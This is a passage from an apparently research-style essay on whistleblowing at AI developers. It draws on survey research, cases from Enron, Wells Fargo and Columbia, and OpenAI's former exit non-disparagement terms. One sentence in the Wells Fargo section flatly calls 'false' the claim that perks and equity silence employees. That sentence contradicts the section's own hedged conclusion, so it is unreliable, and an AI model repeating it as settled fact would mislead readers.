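Identification can also make people protect their employer at others' expense. *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) studied unethical acts that employees commit to help their employer, which it called *unethical pro-organizational behaviour*. It asked employees whether, for example, they would exaggerate the quality of the company's products to customers or conceal damaging information from the public.

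In two surveys, employees who identified strongly with the company were more willing to do such things if they also believed strongly in returning favours. This matters at an AI developer because generous pay and benefits give staff who believe in returning favours more to return. The finding also fits the idea that perks work by making employees feel they owe the company something. But the surveys measured people's general belief in returning favours, rather than how much their employers had given them.

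These findings don't contradict the 40 studies of voice. An employee who identifies with the company may press her manager to improve a test and also help keep a poor result from the public, since both would help the company. For outsiders, her silence would be the greater problem, because they would learn of the danger only if her manager refused to act and she then overcame her loyalty.

Closeness to a boss also has a mixed effect. Research in Morrison's review found that people with a moderately good relationship with their boss spoke up more than those with a poor or very close one. A close relationship makes it easier to arrange a conversation but gives the employee more to lose by criticising the boss.

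### Staff who feel unable to leave

Much of the evidence on continuance commitment, or staying because leaving would mean losing too much, concerns helpfulness in general rather than voice. Meyer and colleagues (2002), in *Affective, Continuance, and Normative Commitment to the Organization*, combined 155 samples totalling about 50,000 employees. They looked at *organizational citizenship behaviour*, a broad category of helpful acts beyond a person's job, such as filling in for an absent colleague.

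Affective commitment, or emotional attachment to the employer, had a correlation of 0.32 with helpful acts. This means that differences in attachment account for about a tenth of the differences in helpfulness (0.32² = 0.10). Continuance commitment, or staying because one can't afford to leave, had a correlation of −0.01. Employees who stayed for that reason were about as helpful as others.

This result doesn't rule out an effect on reporting. People with a lot to lose might raise more problems with their managers, as Hirschman's theory would allow, but never call a journalist. Those effects could cancel out in a general measure of helpfulness, which would hardly capture calls to journalists anyway.

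Questionnaires on continuance commitment also tend to mix two reasons for staying, which are that a person would give up a lot by leaving and that they have nowhere else to go. Rusbult and colleagues expected these to have opposite effects on voice. When both are averaged into one score, an AI researcher with $2 million in unvested shares and three job offers could score the same as a clerk with few savings and no other offer.

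Rusbult and colleagues found only weak signs that investments encourage voice, but poor measurement may have hidden a stronger link. Newton points out that the voice questions in this study, and in a later one by Withey and Cooper, were unreliable. Both sets scored below 0.5 on *Cronbach's alpha*, which is used to check whether questions measure the same thing. Alpha normally runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

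Unreliable questions shrink correlations:

> observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between investments and voice were 0.30, and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.30 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.19, which a small study could easily miss. Unreliable measures would weaken a negative correlation in the same way, so with better questions the researchers might equally have found that investments silence people.

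*Quitting Before Leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) studied people who had begun to detach themselves from their jobs. Those who were more inclined to leave spoke up less with ideas for improvement. This suggests that unvested shares could reduce speaking up without making anyone afraid. A researcher who has lost faith in the company might stay another year for her shares, doing her work but no longer arguing, when she would otherwise have resigned and perhaps been replaced by somebody more engaged.

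An employee who feels detached from the company might be more willing to give a warning. Chamberlin and colleagues found that detachment was related differently to warnings than to suggestions. Someone who expects to leave soon has little reason to suggest a better weekly meeting, but may worry less about offending the boss.

### Good treatment and the missing evidence on perks

Researchers who study how employers treat staff often measure *perceived organizational support*, an employee's sense that the organization values her work and cares about her well-being. Milliken and colleagues cite research by Ashford and others (1998) that found this sense of support affected people's willingness to raise issues with top management. Free meals might add to perceived support, but so might a fair manager or help during an illness.

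Chamberlin, Newton and LePine (2018), in *A meta-analysis of empowerment and voice as transmitters of high-performance managerial practices*, looked at management practices more directly, combining 151 samples with 53,200 employees. They sorted the practices into those that improve skills, such as training, those meant to motivate staff, such as bonuses, and those that give staff opportunities to contribute, such as a say in decisions.

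All three kinds of practice were associated with better job performance, and speaking up seemed to explain part of each link. It explained the most for practices that gave employees opportunities, because employees responded to these especially by speaking up. If an AI developer wants to hear from its staff, letting them influence release decisions looks more promising than paying them more. But the analysis measured what employees thought of a broad mix of practices. It did not test whether adding free lunches or extra leave to an otherwise identical job changed what employees said.

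No survey appears to isolate the effect of perks on speaking up. Companies with the best food and longest leave also tend to pay well, choose their staff carefully and give them interesting work, and any of these could affect how freely people speak. Even a strong correlation between perks and speaking up would therefore be weak evidence that the perks caused it.

Surveys of job satisfaction provide indirect evidence. According to Morrison, the least and most satisfied employees speak up more than those in between. If perks increase satisfaction, they could make an angry engineer content enough to stop complaining, or a content one enthusiastic enough to start offering ideas. The two groups who speak up may also be saying different things, with unhappy employees giving warnings and happy ones making suggestions.

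Suggestion boxes and similar channels don't necessarily bring out warnings either. In one study that Morrison reviewed, employees with more access to such channels said they used them for helpful ideas but became more selective, withholding anything that might disturb the group's harmony. A company could receive hundreds of proposals this way without learning about a failed test.

### When the employer serves the public

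Government employees make a useful comparison because many believe in their employer's mission but have no equity. Researchers use the term *public-service motivation* for the wish to serve the public through one's work.

Brewer and Selden (1998), in *Whistle Blowers in the Federal Civil Service*, used a large survey of American federal employees to compare people who had reported wrongdoing with people who had seen it and kept quiet. The comparison is a good one because everyone in it had something to report. Those who reported gave more weight to the public interest. They also tended to be committed, satisfied employees who did their jobs well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attachment to an employer generally silences people.

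Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, followed up their earlier experiments on fairness and loyalty by studying federal employees. Employees' moral concerns helped to predict who reported wrongdoing, even after the researchers accounted for features of the workplace. The finding matters because it concerns decisions that people said they had made at work rather than responses to hypothetical scenarios. But employees described their motives after the event, and reporting a colleague may have led some of them to see fairness as more important.

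Reporting should be easier for federal employees than for staff at AI developers. Many federal employees have strong protection against dismissal, and the public they want to serve is also, in a sense, their employer. Ines, by contrast, works for a private company whose success could bring her millions of dollars.

Committed staff may also speak up without changing anything. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) recalls the inquiry into Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service, where many nurses, junior doctors and managers gave warnings for years and those in charge declined to act. Later inquiries found similar patterns elsewhere in the health service. These staff had a strong public mission and no shares. A survey that measured only whether staff stayed silent would have missed the main problem, which was the failure to act on their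 warnings.

The paper also offers a theory of why colleagues don't back up someone who reports. To confirm a report, they have to give evidence, which invites questions about their own conduct. When a whole department has worked badly, those questions could hurt anyone who testifies, so people who privately believe the report stay silent. Ines's colleagues would be in a similar position if they had signed off the four-day test, and they might not support her complaint even if they fully agreed with it.

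### From intention to action

Many surveys ask people what they would do if they discovered wrongdoing, because few employees in any sample have discovered it. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) tested how far such answers can substitute for data on real behaviour. It combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people.

Personal characteristics, conditions at work and the nature of the wrongdoing were all more strongly linked to people's intention to report than to actual reporting. A factor that seems to make employees much more outspoken in a questionnaire may therefore make little difference when they face a real decision. Retaliation seemed to depend mainly on the setting, which suggests that even a careful and respected whistleblower can face retaliation in a hostile workplace.

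The gap is understandable, because a survey respondent can report an imaginary manager without having to face him at work, and can't put off the decision until the problem no longer seems urgent.

Some influences on reporting may be stronger in practice than in surveys, because people can easily be brave when the money at stake is hypothetical. An employee might tell a researcher that a large grant of shares wouldn't stop her from reporting a danger, then find that it does when she owns the shares and has agreed to buy a house with them. Surveys of intentions may therefore overstate the influence of moral convictions and understate that of equity.

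### What managers and questionnaires miss

Newton notes that many studies ask managers how often their staff speak up, rather than asking the employees themselves. This prevents one person's mood from affecting both of the measures being correlated. But managers can't count complaints that went to a hotline, a regulator or another manager, so an employee who gave up on her boss and went to the board would appear silent.

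Managers also remember some people's contributions better than others'. In one study that Morrison reviewed, supervisors gave higher-status employees more credit for speaking up even when lower-status employees did it more often. If managers also tend to like and promote committed staff, part of the link between commitment and voice may come from what managers remember rather than how often employees speak up.

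Managers who judge by their own experience may overestimate how free others feel to give feedback. Lewis Silkin's *From employee voice to employee influence* (2026) cites a 2025 Deloitte survey in which 74% of managers, but only about a third of workers, felt empowered to give feedback on how to make their work more valuable.

Most surveys are also *cross-sectional*, meaning they measure everything at a single point in time, so they leave out everyone who has already resigned. Suppose ten researchers at an AI developer lose faith in the company, seven leave, and the three who stay say nothing. A survey the next month would show that nearly everybody is committed and that the few who aren't are quiet. It would not include anything the seven said as they left.

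Even a weekly survey can miss a serious concern. Tamme and Levin describe a consulting firm of about 30,000 employees that regularly asks project teams how work is going. They propose an experiment there to compare human and automated ways of listening to staff. In the part of the firm they plan to study, the response rate was 60% in 2025. In one month they sampled, about 19% of surveys included a written comment.

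The 40% who did not respond could change the result a lot. If nine in ten respondents say they feel safe speaking up, the true figure for all staff could be from 54%, if no one else feels safe, to 94%, if everyone else does. People who distrust the company have an obvious reason not to answer, so the lower half of that range deserves particular attention.

The survey's ratings cover topics such as learning, workload, trust in the team and how the project is going overall. Ines likes her colleagues and learns from them, so she could honestly give good marks for nearly all of these and still believe that the safety test was worthless. She would have to mention the test in her answer to one of two open questions, which ask what went well and what the team should do differently. Tamme and Levin plan to count taking part in the survey as one measure of voice, so she would count as having spoken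 up even if she left both answers blank.

They intend to link consultants' answers to their performance ratings through a permanent identifier for each person. Researchers need such a link to follow people over time. But an employee who suspects that her managers could make the same link has a good reason to leave her doubts out of the survey, especially if those managers also decide her next share grant.

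Interviews can bring out concerns that ratings don't capture, though people may hesitate to share them with another person. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) suggests that people feel less judged by an automated interviewer and so are more willing to disclose sensitive things, but that their accounts tend to be less detailed. For someone like Ines, who gets to read the transcript may matter more than whether the interviewer is a person or a bot.

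## Cases from technology, finance and spaceflight

Sworn testimony and official inquiries concern decisions that people made with their own careers at stake. They sometimes also show how, over several days, someone wrote a warning, decided against it and went back to work. A survey can record that the person kept quiet, but it seldom captures this sequence of events.

### Thirty people who spoke

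In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) compared 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, whose cases date from 1978 to 2020. They drew the names at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields about the person, the organization, the wrongdoing and what followed.

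The typical whistleblower in Beri and Baker's 30 cases was about 45, well educated and doing well in a large organization. They found retaliation in 17 cases and couldn't tell in three because the sources were unclear, so the true number is between 17 and 20.

| Feature of the case | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Motives at least partly moral | 87% or more |
| Motives included a grudge | 33% or more |
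| Motives included money | 27% |
| First report went outside the organization | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organization | 83% or more |
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Reporting harmed the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| Reporting helped the whistleblower's career | 17–30% |

Half of these people first told somebody inside the organization, but most eventually reported to a regulator, a journalist or another outsider. Many external reports therefore seem to follow internal ones that didn't work.

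Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several accounts of each case and looking at what colleagues who kept quiet stood to gain or lose. They also cite a study by Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) of whistleblowers in the drug industry. These whistleblowers could collect a share of the money recovered, yet they most often gave integrity, justice and altruism as their reasons.

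Money was a motive for eight of the 30 (27%). Five hoped for a reward from outside, and five expected to gain from their own employer, as an auditor might for uncovering fraud, so two must have had both motives. But only four people used a legal process that could have paid them, so 27% is a poor estimate of how many would respond if everyone could claim a reward.

Beri and Baker's data also include money only as a reason to speak up. They recorded five possible deterrents: retaliation, legal trouble, social pressure, doubt that anybody would act, and worry about the effect on the organization. Lost pay or shares would count, if at all, as retaliation, so the data can't show whether the prospect of losing them kept anyone from reporting. In 13 of the cases, the organization was part of a government and had no shares to give.

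Worry about the effect on the organization was a deterrent for only two of the 30 whistleblowers. This figure can't show how often loyalty keeps people quiet, because employees who stayed silent out of loyalty would not be on a list of whistleblowers.

The same problem affects the finding about moral motives. Suppose 1,000 employees notice wrongdoing and 870 of them are morally troubled by it. Thirty employees report it, including 26 of the troubled ones. A researcher who studied only those 30 would find moral motives in 87% of cases and might conclude that moral concern leads people to report. Yet about 3% of the troubled employees reported the wrongdoing, and so did about 3% of the rest, so moral concern made no difference to whether they reported it.

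Beri and Baker acknowledge this flaw. They collected notes on colleagues who had kept quiet, but found the notes too sparse and imprecise to publish. Outsiders face the same difficulty with AI developers. They know that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and criticised it publicly, but they can't identify colleagues who shared his worries and never mentioned them.

The lists also favour famous people. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, probably because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become well known.

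Beri and Baker nonetheless recommend paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of any penalty than American financial regulators offer. They argue that whistleblowers may give up exceptionally lucrative careers and that, because the field is small, former colleagues could make their lives unpleasant. They base this advice more on economic theory and the size of AI salaries than on the 30 cases.

### Three organizations

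Detailed histories of single organizations have an advantage over a list of whistleblowers because they also cover people who knew about a problem and kept quiet. The table compares such histories of an energy company, a bank and a public space agency.

| | Enron | Wells Fargo | NASA, before the loss of Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff could lose | Jobs, and savings in company shares | Jobs, and careers in banking | Standing with colleagues and managers |
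| Mission | Pride in success, with no strong social purpose | Sales targets | Human spaceflight |
| Who knew | Finance staff and several business units | Branch workers and some managers | Engineers at NASA and its contractors |
| Who reported, and to whom | A vice-president, to the chairman | Branch workers, to the ethics line and a federal agency | Engineers, to their managers |

### Enron: savings, faith and one memo

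Enron shares made up 63% of the assets in its employees' retirement savings plan at the end of 2000, according to *Private Pensions* (2002), testimony by the head of GAO, Congress's audit office. A share traded for more than $80 in January 2001 and was worth less than 70 cents a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Enron Bankruptcy and Employer Stock in Retirement Plans*. If an employee had $100,000 in the plan, with the average proportion in Enron stock, $63,000 of it would have shrunk to about $550.

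Enron matched part of employees' retirement contributions with company shares they couldn't sell until they turned 50. But employees had chosen to buy 89% of the Enron stock in the plan, according to figures in PLANSPONSOR's *Enron Hearings to Consider Enron Impact* (2002). Enron stock made up 63% of the plan, so the matching shares were only about 7% of it (0.63 × 0.11). The plan offered 18 investments, and employees could sell Enron shares bought with their own contributions without restriction, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Post-Enron Pension Reform Aims to Educate and Protect Employees*.

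People who knew that Enron was hiding huge losses are unlikely to have left their pensions in its stock. Most staff probably held the shares because they already trusted the company, so the shares alone can't explain why they didn't raise the alarm.

Sherron Watkins, an accountant and vice-president at Enron, came across losses in the summer of 2001. Enron owned volatile investments, and entities called the Raptors had promised to cover any fall in their value. But the Raptors had little to pay with except Enron's own shares. When both the investments and the shares fell, the Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million that they could not pay. Enron had already counted $500 million from these deals as revenue in 2000.

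Watkins testified in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002) that the arrangement was "common knowledge" among finance staff and in the units that used it. She was shocked that colleagues could explain it without sounding concerned. Most seemed to think some accounting rule allowed it. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and its law firm, Vinson & Elkins, had both approved the Raptors, and a company lawyer asked Watkins how she could be right when two such firms disagreed.

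In Kunda's terms, the two firms had given reasons good enough to persuade a neutral observer. Many of Watkins's colleagues therefore probably had no concerns to keep quiet about.

Others at Enron had concerns. Watkins quoted a manager who called the company "crooked" and wished somebody would catch it. Cliff Baxter, a senior executive, told her he had often complained to the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, about deals with partnerships that Enron's own finance chief ran. He said he would have pushed harder if he had known anything was illegal. In Whistleblower Network News' *I Am a Person of Faith*, Watkins said she was the only one of about 8,000 Houston-area staff to write a memo alerting management. Even if that is true, counting memos would leave out Baxter's complaints.

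Watkins did not take her concerns to Skilling or to her own boss, the finance chief Andrew Fastow. She testified that confronting either of them would have been a "job terminating move", and she expected it to achieve nothing. On August 14, 2001, the day she learned that Skilling had resigned, she wrote anonymously to the chairman, Kenneth Lay. She met Lay in person eight days later.

Her memo shows how a stake in a company can encourage an employee to report risks internally. According to Rediff, she warned that her eight years at Enron would be worth nothing on her résumé if the company collapsed in scandal. PBS quotes a passage in which she also asked whether those who "didn't get rich" could afford to stay. Staff who had made a fortune could survive the company's failure, but the others had to think about their next job. So wealth may have made it easier to stay and do nothing, although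 in other circumstances it makes speaking up easier.

Lay ordered an investigation but gave it to Vinson & Elkins, against Watkins's advice. The firm agreed not to second-guess the accounting, even though her complaint was entirely about the accounting. Her warning still had some effect. Fox News' *Whistleblower* reported that, under cross-examination in 2006, Watkins acknowledged that Lay had moved her away from Fastow, passed Fastow over for promotion and eventually closed the Raptors. She maintained that Lay should have corrected all of Enron's misleading results.

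Within two days of her meeting with Lay, Enron asked for legal advice on dismissing her. The lawyer warned that a dismissed employee might try to convince a government agency that the company's accounts were misleading, according to Fox News' *Enron Got Advice on How to Deal With Inquisitive Employees*. The risk that she would go to the government therefore gave Enron a reason not to punish her for raising concerns internally.

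Watkins kept a job but had little to do. Accountancy Age's *Profile* (2003) calls it a "non-job". She said it became very hard for Enron to let her go after Congress released her memos to the press in January 2002. She left that November and later told the court that experts considered her unemployable, though she was earning $20,000 to $30,000 a speech. It is unclear how much of the damage to her career came from speaking up, because her outside job prospects disappeared when Enron announced its losses, before the public knew about her memos.

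Watkins also sold about $30,000 of Enron shares at the end of August 2001, and more in October. She later admitted that these sales were improper because she knew more than other investors did. Rose and colleagues suggested that people who can sell their shares will do so and then stay silent. Watkins sold hers after warning the chairman, so being free to sell didn't stop her from reporting internally. She didn't go to a regulator or the press in those months, but nothing in her testimony links that to her shares.

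### Wells Fargo: did nobody speak up?

In September 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties because staff had opened up to two million accounts without customers' permission (Fortune, 2016). The staff were trying to meet sales goals. Two months later, in an article on his research, AthensCEO quoted Rajgopal, one of the researchers who had linked stock options to a lack of whistleblowers, as saying that although 5,300 employees were involved, "no one spoke up", because they feared for their jobs.

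The claim that perks, equity and a sense of mission keep employees from reporting risks is false. Bill Bado, a banker in Pennsylvania, refused orders to open phony accounts, called the ethics line and e-mailed human resources in September 2013. CNNMoney (2016) obtained a copy of the e-mail. The bank dismissed him for lateness eight days after he sent it. Birinder Kaur Shankar, who worked in Colorado, reported the same kind of abuse in 2013 and filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department in July 2014, according to Fortune (2016). Her complaint, which described the unauthorized accounts, came more than two years before the settlement.

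For CNNMoney's *I called the Wells Fargo ethics line and was fired* (2016), reporters interviewed four former employees, including Bado, who believed the bank had fired them for reporting, and six more who said they had seen similar behaviour. A former human resources official said managers could retaliate by firing someone for arriving at 8:32 instead of 8:30. In Financial Advisor's *Wells Fargo's Stars Thrived While 5,000 Workers Got Fired*, another worker said he lost his job two months after he complained to the hotline.

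The evidence that these people reported problems is stronger than the evidence about why they lost their jobs. NPR's *Fired Wells Fargo Employees Allege Attempts to Blow the Whistle* (2016) describes a banker, David, who had resisted the sales goals and reported colleagues who broke the rules. The bank said it dismissed him for accepting a credit card application that the applicant's relative had signed. David said his manager had approved it. The bank's new chief executive said the bank had handled most ethics-line cases appropriately but admitted there were exceptions.

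Rajgopal may still be right that most of the people involved kept quiet. A handful of former employees who spoke up are enough to disprove "no one", but they don't show how common speaking up was. His mistake is easy to make because outsiders can't easily tell a bank that ignores calls to its hotline from one whose staff never call.

These workers had little in common with AI researchers. They had sales quotas rather than a cause, and they described losing jobs and careers, not valuable shares. Speaking up could still do them serious harm. The bank put a mark on David's employment record, and he told NPR that he could no longer get work in banking, was earning the minimum wage and had declared bankruptcy. Other former staff described similar marks in NPR's *Workers Say Wells Fargo Unfairly Scarred Their Careers*.

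A ruined record increases the pay premium over the next-best job in the cost formula, because the next-best job is now outside the industry. If a hypothetical banker's pay drops from $40,000 a year to $15,000, she loses $250,000 over ten years without ever having owned a share, and that could ruin her financially. Ines could lose far more, $2.9 million, but she would keep her vested shares and could probably find another well-paid job.

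If fear can silence people in ordinary branch jobs, silence at an AI developer is weak evidence that its shares or mission keep employees quiet.

### Columbia: how a concern faded

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA is a public agency, so its engineers had no shares in it, although they worked with employees of private contractors who may have owned shares in their own companies. The shuttle's workers were devoted to their work, and a member of the accident board, quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, said they were "working their hearts out".

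Worry about foam had been fading for two decades. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*, the shuttle's designers were extremely concerned about it because parts of the heat shield were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. But foam came off on most flights, and the shuttles kept landing safely. After a large piece broke away in 1983, NASA repaired the heat shield and closed the matter without correcting the cause. By 1992, one office was calling such damage an accepted risk, and another said it was not a safety issue.

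In October 2002 another large piece of foam came off the same place. Managers decided to fly two more missions before they had finished investigating, and Columbia's was the second. NASA's safety office put the chance of losing foam from that area again at 1% a flight, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that it had happened on about 10% of flights. At that rate, the chance of losing foam there at least once in two flights was about 19% (1 − 0.9²), compared with about 2% under the safety office's estimate.

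Engineers noticed the foam strike on Columbia the day after launch and made three separate requests for military photographs of the wing. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, but she never asked the team analysing the damage. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

The engineers took this as a refusal of their own request, though it was partly a response to an earlier one. They learned that only a "mandatory" need would change the decision, but they couldn't prove such a need without the photographs. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. Ines faces much the same problem with her shortened test.

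Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, wrote an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible". In it he cited the safety posters around the building that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told investigators he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

The next day a mission control representative offered to pursue the photographs by another route. According to the board, Rocha declined because he thought managers would still have to agree. According to a NASA account, he instead made a second attempt through mission control. The photographs were never taken.

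On January 24, so many engineers came to hear the damage analysis that they lined the hallway outside. The analysis team stressed how uncertain its results were but concluded that they did not show a danger to the flight. An hour later, a manager summarized the analysis for Ham's team without its charts. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes didn't mention the foam.

Two days later Rocha telephoned analysts at Boeing, one of the contractors, and their confidence reassured him. On January 27 a manager asked him and several colleagues whether they agreed that the strike posed no danger to the flight. They all did, although most of the engineers involved still wanted the photographs. If someone had surveyed them that afternoon, few would have reported withholding a safety concern.

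Engineers later said they hadn't been more vocal because they feared that colleagues and managers would ridicule them. Many had also taken part in the earlier review that cleared the shuttle to fly despite the foam losses, so calling the foam dangerous would have contradicted their own work.

The mission may have contributed by making managers reluctant to delay. If the foam was a danger, NASA would have had to postpone the next flight and the launch of a part of the International Space Station that managers badly wanted in orbit. Ham was due to help manage that flight. A release date at an AI developer could have a similar effect on managers, even if every engineer there felt free to criticise the company. But the board also blamed NASA's hierarchy, its past luck with foam and a weakened safety organization, and its report doesn't show how much the mission mattered compared with these.

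### What one case can establish

A financial stake doesn't always keep employees from reporting risks. Watkins was a loyal employee who owned shares and depended on Enron's reputation, and she still warned the chairman. Employees can also stay silent for other reasons, as Rocha did when he didn't send his strongest warning even though he had no shares to protect.

A well-documented case can also show how employees come to stay silent. No dataset of lawsuits would include Rocha's e-mail, and a questionnaire would probably count him as someone who had spoken up, because he had asked for photographs. Only the day-by-day record shows that he made that request and held back his alarm in the same week.

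These cases can't show how common such problems are, because researchers and journalists don't choose them at random. Suppose engineers at 200 organizations each raise a serious concern. Managers fix the problem at 160 of them, and ten of the other 40 suffer a disaster. If investigators study only the ten disasters, they will find that managers ignored a warning every time, even though managers acted on four out of five warnings overall.

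Hindsight also makes these cases harder to judge. Foam had struck shuttles on many flights that landed safely, and nobody searched the e-mails from those missions for doubts that engineers had dropped. After a disaster, an unsent message looks like a suppressed warning, but if Columbia had landed safely, Rocha's might have looked like passing frustration.

Comparing organizations such as Enron and NASA doesn't isolate the effect of equity or mission either, because they also differed in their work, their managers, their legal duties and the kind of harm they risked. It would be better to compare colleagues in one organization who knew the same facts. Many of Enron's finance staff knew how the Raptors worked, and a few of them complained. A researcher who knew what each of them owned could check whether those who complained had less to lose, though they might also have differed in rank or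 how well they understood the accounts.

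## Leaving an AI developer: exit contracts, forfeited shares and the law

After Ines resigns, going public should cost her only the $90,000 that the story would take off the value of her $3.0 million in vested shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit contracts could raise that loss to the full $3.0 million.

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

In early 2024, OpenAI told departing staff in its exit letter that their equity would stop vesting on their last day (OpenAI, 2024). They then had 60 days to sign a "release of claims", a promise not to sue, if they wanted to keep the equity that had already vested. Employers often ask for such a release in return for severance pay, but OpenAI offered only the equity that staff had already earned.

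Besides ruling out lawsuits, the release contained a *non-disparagement clause*, a contract term that forbids a person to criticise the company. It barred Ines from making any "disparaging" or "derogatory" statement to any third party in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. The clause had no end date and no exception for true statements. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it would have covered criticism based entirely on public information.

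She also had to keep the release's terms secret forever. She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if one of them told anybody else. If she broke any of these promises, OpenAI could claim damages and take back her equity. Most disputes would go to private arbitration instead of court.

A departing OpenAI employee had seven days to sign the release before it became void, although the letter gave her 60. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who revealed the documents, found this seven-day deadline in two cases and noted that it left little time to find a lawyer.

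The power to cancel shares came from an earlier agreement, which OpenAI (2023) wrote for the company that held its staff's equity. If leavers didn't sign a release within 60 days, their units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero". The agreement mentioned only a general release of claims, but the wording had to be acceptable to the company. OpenAI could therefore add a ban on criticism to the release and require leavers to accept it to keep their equity.

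The agreement also let the company remove a holder and cancel her units if it decided in good faith that her continued ownership would seriously harm its interests. The company decided who could take part in tender offers, too. Piper reported that when one departing employee refused to sign and went to a lawyer, OpenAI stopped warning that it could cancel his equity and instead told him it could stop him from selling it. Shares in a private company are worth little to someone who needs the money but isn't allowed to sell them.

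The release still allowed Ines to give information to any state or federal agency, although she gave up any money she might receive as a result. The threat therefore applied mainly to people who wanted to talk to journalists or the public.

### Altman's reply and the company's reversal

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he hadn't known about the clause and should have. Business Insider noted that he had signed the 2023 equity documents. His signature makes it hard to blame the clause on a junior lawyer, though it doesn't prove that he had read it. An employment lawyer quoted in the same article called a threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

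On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would, whether or not they had signed its exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only then, according to Quartz.

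Former employees still had a duty of confidentiality, which came from a separate agreement they had signed when they joined. In the 2024 release, this duty covered policies, procedures, staffing and practices. After the reversal, Ines could have told a newspaper that OpenAI was careless, but she could not safely have added that managers gave her team four days to test a dangerous model. Readers would need that detail to judge whether she was right.

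They also still depended on the company for a chance to sell their shares. In the message that Bloomberg quotes, the company promised not to cancel units but didn't promise everyone a place in the next tender offer. Two years later, a former OpenAI researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing" about vested equity he couldn't sell, which made up a huge proportion of his net worth.

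### How much silence the contracts explain

OpenAI may never have taken any shares, but the threat could still have kept people quiet. Suppose Ines believed there was a 20% chance that the company would cancel her $3.0 million in shares if she spoke publicly. If it didn't, she would still lose the $90,000 from the fall in the share price.

> expected cost = 0.2 × $3.0m + 0.8 × $0.09m = $0.672m

Ines would give up $500,000 to have the safety test done properly. Without the threat, she would go public if she thought the story had at least an 18% chance of achieving that, but the threat would keep her quiet even if she were certain of success. If everybody reasoned as she did, OpenAI would never have to cancel any equity to keep people quiet.

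Piper reported that most former employees gave in to the pressure. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI insiders, cites a count of over 500 former employees bound by the agreement, five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. But the 500 are people who could have signed, because outsiders had no way to check whether each one did. The number released is probably far higher than five, because former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI might still have been unsure whether they could admit that the agreement existed.

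Because of the exit contracts, outsiders could learn almost nothing from the silence of someone who left OpenAI before May 2024. A researcher who thought the safety tests were worthless would have signed the contract and said nothing, as would one who had found a better job. Nobody knows how many of those who left kept quiet about such concerns.

The exit contracts do much less to explain why people still working at OpenAI kept quiet. Staff saw the release only when they resigned, and Bloomberg describes employees raising concerns about it after Vox's report. The threat to their shares can't have silenced employees who didn't know about it. It would have given those who did know another reason not to fall out with the company, but they already had unvested shares to protect and dismissal to fear.

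Some insiders have avoided these obstacles by raising concerns anonymously through journalists. AIWI found 16 such cases at AI and technology companies between March 2025 and February 2026. In one, which is close to what worries Ines, OpenAI insiders said that safety evaluations of the company's main models had shrunk from months to days.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later without signing the non-disparagement clause, according to Time. He believed this would cost him his vested equity. AIWI puts the equity at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with roughly $350,000. On the logarithmic scale used for Ines, that loss is ln(1/0.15) = 1.90 units, nearly three times the figure for losing half of one's wealth.

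OpenAI's promise of May 23 covered people who had refused to sign, so it should have let him keep his shares. He couldn't have counted on that when he refused. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say that the company retreated because of media coverage and that the law offered him little protection.

Kokotajlo's choice shows that even a large stake doesn't silence everybody. But, like the cases of other famous whistleblowers, it can't show how often such a stake does keep people quiet. His aim was also unusual. He had already decided to leave, and he wanted to be free to criticise the company whenever he later saw a need, rather than to make one particular report. To keep that freedom he gave up, as far as he knew, his claim to the money.

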